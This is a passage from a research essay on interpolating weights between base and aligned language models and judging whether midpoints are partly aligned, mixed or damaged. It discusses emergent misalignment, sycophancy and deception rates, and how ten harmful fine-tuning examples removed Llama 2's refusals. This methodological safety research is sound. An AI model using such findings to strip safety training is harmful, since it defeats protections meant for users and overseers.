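Tests for damage should use tasks that both endpoints can do. A low score on instruction following may only mean that the interpolated model resembles its base model. A score well below those of both endpoints on a task such as simple arithmetic or continuing a news story is much better evidence of damage.

A damaged model can look safe. In Larsen's experiment, the rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature. Larsen suggests that the models may have been writing less coherent text that failed to engage with the request. A test that counts every failure to help as a refusal would make such a model seem more aligned.

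Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples such as insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, offers a partial way to tell misaligned models from damaged ones. Nadaf has a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so garbled text does not count. Studies still have to report the share of incoherent answers. If 60 of 100 responses are garbled and the model refuses in 20 of the other 40, the refusal rate among coherent responses is 50%, which looks healthy if the garbled responses go unreported.

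Formatting errors can make a working model look damaged, as the wrong marker may have done in Wu and colleagues' experiment. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, a similar problem lowered the IFEval scores of smaller reasoning models made by adding one model's weight change to another, but the models did well on a knowledge test that did not depend on the marker.

In 2025, Arturi and colleagues interpolated between models that had become misaligned after training on different narrow datasets. The models in between remained coherent and broadly misaligned, which is evidence that interpolation did not damage them. But because both endpoints were misaligned, the result cannot show whether models between an aligned and a misaligned endpoint would be partly aligned or mixed. Interpolating between a misaligned model and the aligned model it came from would be a better test.

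### Random moves of the same length

An interpolated model's weights lie a certain distance from the tuned model's, in a particular direction. Moving the tuned model's weights the same distance in a random direction shows how much of the change in behaviour is due to distance alone.

Kiss and colleagues used this control on image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts, reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, and moved a short way along the line between them. Accuracy rose slightly near each end before falling towards the middle. They then moved in several other directions from the same networks. The table shows the average change in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, for networks 4, 8 and 16 times the standard width.

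| Direction of the short move | 4× width | 8× width | 16× width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a trained network with matched neurons | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Towards a trained network without matching | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Towards a random point at the same distance | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Towards a randomly reflected network | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Kiss and colleagues made the reflected network by reversing the difference between the two networks for a random half of the weights. Each weight still changed by the same amount, but only half of the changes were towards the other network. This removed the gain, as did choosing a random point. The gains are small, but the gain at each width is an average of 100 measurements, so chance is unlikely to explain it in the widest networks.

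The direction mattered even though the moved network did not copy the farther network's answers. At the greatest width, it gave the same answer as the nearer network on about 9,880 of 10,000 test images. Its corrections of the nearer network's mistakes matched the farther network's answers 41 times on average, and an unrelated third network's 39 times. So a change that depends on the direction is not by itself evidence of a mixture.

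We can adapt both controls to a tuned language model. The interpolated model has the weights θ_tuned − (1 − λ)Δ. The two controls at the same distance are

random direction: θ_tuned + (1 − λ)‖Δ‖u

random signs: θ_tuned + (1 − λ)(s ∘ Δ)

where u is a random direction of length 1, and s ∘ Δ multiplies each entry of Δ by +1 or −1 at random. The second control is stricter because it concentrates the change in the same weights as tuning did. For the first, it helps to match the length layer by layer. Peng and colleagues did something similar, scaling each layer of their random directions to the size of that layer's weights. Near λ = 0, the controls should start from the base model instead.

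If refusals weaken along the line but not in the random controls, distance alone does not explain the change. If harmless abilities fail equally in both, a move of that size probably just damages the model. Several random controls are necessary, especially for long moves. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which changes activations instead of weights, one of three random pushes partly collapsed refusals when the push was larger than the activation.

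Passing the random control shows that the direction matters, but not that it matters because of alignment. Chen and colleagues' plateaus show that most random moves of this length change very little, whereas moves along directions learned in training tend to have large effects. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) shows this contrast in activations. Moving halfway towards the activations from a clean version of the same input corrected 51.4% of a model's failures, while random moves of equal length corrected 2.8%.

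A better control would be a tuning direction of equal length that has little to do with alignment, such as the change from training on mathematics. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use a related control for emergent misalignment. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they train a second model on the same prompts with good answers. Comparing the two models separates the effect of the bad answers from the effect of further training on the same subject.

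### Does the weight difference carry only alignment?

Δ contains more than alignment, as Gemma's rising mathematics scores show, so λ doesn't simply measure how much alignment a model has received. Some of the other changes could easily be mistaken for alignment. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) measures how often a model accepts a false statement inserted into its prompt. When the statement is short and unsupported, a base Llama model accepts it 67.5% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 26.3%. When a coherent passage supports the statement, both accept it more than 95% of the time. A midpoint model that accepted short false claims more often than the tuned model might seem more sycophantic, when it actually differs in how it weighs the prompt against its own knowledge.

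Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the part of Δ responsible for safety can be separated from the rest. They compared the base and aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models and found the directions in which alignment had changed each weight matrix most. They then trained the aligned models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay in those directions.

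Ponkshe and colleagues found that both harmful training and mathematics training were more effective when restricted to these directions than to random ones. If the directions were specific to safety, the restriction should have affected harmfulness much more than mathematics. The advantage over random directions was sometimes small. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, unrestricted harmful training raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 2.80 to 4.07. With three-quarters of the directions kept, the score was 3.66 for the main alignment directions and about 3.55 for two random controls. For the smallest Qwen model, the corresponding scores were 1.90, 1.92 and 1.83, so the alignment directions had no consistent advantage.

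Two further tests support their conclusion more strongly. When they trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, removing the alignment directions from the weight change lowered both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. They also compared the main directions of the different weight changes. In the aligned models, the directions from useful and harmful training overlapped more with each other than with those from alignment.

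*AsFT* (2025) argues the opposite, that the direction from the base to the aligned model does encode safety. It reports that harmful training moves the weights mostly at right angles to this direction, and that the weights can move much farther along it than along the harmful direction while the model stays safe. These findings are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because a direction can affect safety and many other things too.

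Neither study both scales Δ itself and measures safety separately from other abilities, so they do not show which hypothesis describes the middle of the line. But if Ponkshe and colleagues are right, no simple choice of directions will produce a version of Δ that changes only alignment.

### Rewriting or reweighting

The midpoint model's likely behaviour also depends on how tuning changes the network internally. If tuning mostly strengthens or weakens an existing mechanism, interpolation could plausibly set it to an intermediate strength, but if tuning replaces the mechanism, the midpoint contains parts of the old and new ones, which may not work well together.

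Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied two behaviours, getting stuck in repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated view regardless of its merits). For each behaviour, they selected a small set of the network's internal units that predicted it and found the few directions in which the activity of those units varied most. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour and measured how far these directions moved, using an overlap score that equals 1 when the directions span the same space as in the base model.

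Supervised tuning left an average overlap of 0.745 and an average angle of 25 degrees. The other method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. When applied to the base model, DPO left an overlap of 0.939 and an angle of 7.6 degrees. DPO after supervised tuning did not restore the original directions. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning tends to rewrite a behaviour's internal geometry, while preference training mostly reweights it.

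Most assistants go through supervised tuning first, so the line from the base model probably includes some rewriting. That need not ruin the midpoint, because the average of two vectors of equal length at an angle φ has cos(φ/2) times that length. This is 98% at 25 degrees and still 71% at 90 degrees. This is only a rough guide, because Wang, Yang and colleagues measured activations and did not interpolate between weights. If supervised tuning also moved the weights farther than DPO did, distance could explain part of the difference between the methods.

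*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds more continuity between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. It identifies two groups of attention heads that contribute to sycophancy, one in earlier and one in later layers. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads are the same in both versions. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads have an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. If this effect changed at a steady rate during interpolation, it would be about 0.084 at the midpoint. Measuring it there would directly test for partial alignment in this behaviour.

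### Using interpolated models as doses

Researchers sometimes need models that differ only in how aligned they are, for example to test whether a monitoring method still works when alignment is weak. Interpolated models are a convenient source because they need no further training. Activation experiments give some reason to think that alignment can be varied by degrees. Nadaf added a set of directions associated with reckless personas to the activations of an aligned 14-billion-parameter model, and the share of misaligned answers rose with the size of the addition, reaching 45.4%. A random addition of equal size had no effect.

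The pretrained model at λ = 0 may already be partly aligned, because some developers include instructions and answers in pretraining. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 base models can already follow instructions, while Gemma 2 base models score only about 1.2 out of 5. The same λ therefore corresponds to different degrees of alignment in different model families, so researchers should measure each disposition at both endpoints before treating λ as a scale for it.

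A single misalignment score would also be too coarse. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. For behaviours such as deception, they count only prompts that the model answers, so the rates can mislead when refusals also change along the line. For example, a base model might answer 100 prompts and deceive on 30, while the tuned model answers 40 and deceives on 12. Both have a deception rate of 30%, although the tuned model deceives on far fewer prompts.

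Capability is the main confounder. Matching models on one test is not enough, because mathematics and instruction following improve at different rates along the line. A developer could instead change the endpoints by first training a model to be helpful without teaching it to refuse, and then training that model further on refusals. Both endpoints would be capable assistants, so models along the line between them would differ more in safety training than in general ability. The developer should still check knowledge, mathematics and instruction following at every point tested along the line, since Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest that refusal training will affect them too.

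Interpolated models can also be compared with checkpoints from the tuning run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models trained on narrow harmful data usually master the task before they become broadly misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of task performance. Training can change an ability first and a disposition later, whereas interpolation moves every weight by the same fraction of its total change.

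Peng and colleagues saved a model after each pass through its harmful training data and projected the checkpoints onto the line between the first and last. For a checkpoint with weights θₜ, the position of the nearest point on the line is

λₜ = (θₜ − θ_base) · Δ / ‖Δ‖²

Suppose a checkpoint has travelled 0.6 times the length of Δ and its nearest point on the line is λ = 0.5. By Pythagoras, it lies about 0.33 lengths of Δ away from the line. If it still behaves like the interpolated model at 0.5, with similar abilities and similar log-odds on individual requests, we have good reason to call the interpolated model half-tuned. If it behaves differently, the interpolated model may still be useful, but it does not represent a stage of training.

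The last test is how each interpolated model responds to further training. A weak tendency to refuse should be easier to remove, so partly aligned models should need fewer harmful examples than the tuned model before they stop refusing. They should also need less additional alignment training to match it. The number of harmful examples has to be very small, because differences between the interpolated models would be hard to see after a large change. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, training on ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2's chat model answered from 0.2% to 85.2%.

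This test has two confounders. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that whether narrow training causes misalignment can depend on superficial properties of the data, so the experiment should use several datasets. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment spreads more between subjects on tasks that the aligned model had learned well. Misalignment could therefore spread more widely in a tuned model than in a midpoint model simply because the tuned model is more capable.

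Attack prompts written for the tuned model are also a poor way to compare interpolated models. Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to a chat model's weights could make such prompts much less effective, though only four of the prompts they tried on Llama 2 worked on the unchanged model. An interpolated model might resist an attack only because the attacker optimised the prompt for slightly different weights. Plain harmful requests avoid this problem, as do attacks optimised separately for each model.

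The table sets out what we could conclude from the main outcomes.

| Outcome | What we could conclude |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of refusing lie between the endpoints on most prompts, harmless abilities are intact and the controls change little | The model is partly aligned in its refusals |
| On each prompt, the log-odds are close to those of one endpoint | It is a mixture by prompt, and the average shows how many prompts have switched |
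| Responses to the same prompt fall into two types, each typical of one endpoint | It is a mixture by sample |
| Abilities fall below both endpoints | It is damaged and unsuitable as a dose; if the random controls fail too, the size of the move is a likely cause |
| An equally long move along an unrelated tuning direction has the same effect | The effect is not specific to alignment |
| Refusals, honesty and sycophancy change at different positions | λ is not a single dose, and each behaviour needs its own scale |
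| A tuning checkpoint with matching abilities has different dispositions | The model does not stand for a stage of training |

One model can show several of these outcomes at once. For example, its politeness might be partly aligned, its refusals might match the aligned model on some prompts and the pretrained model on others, and its use of a formatting marker might be damaged.
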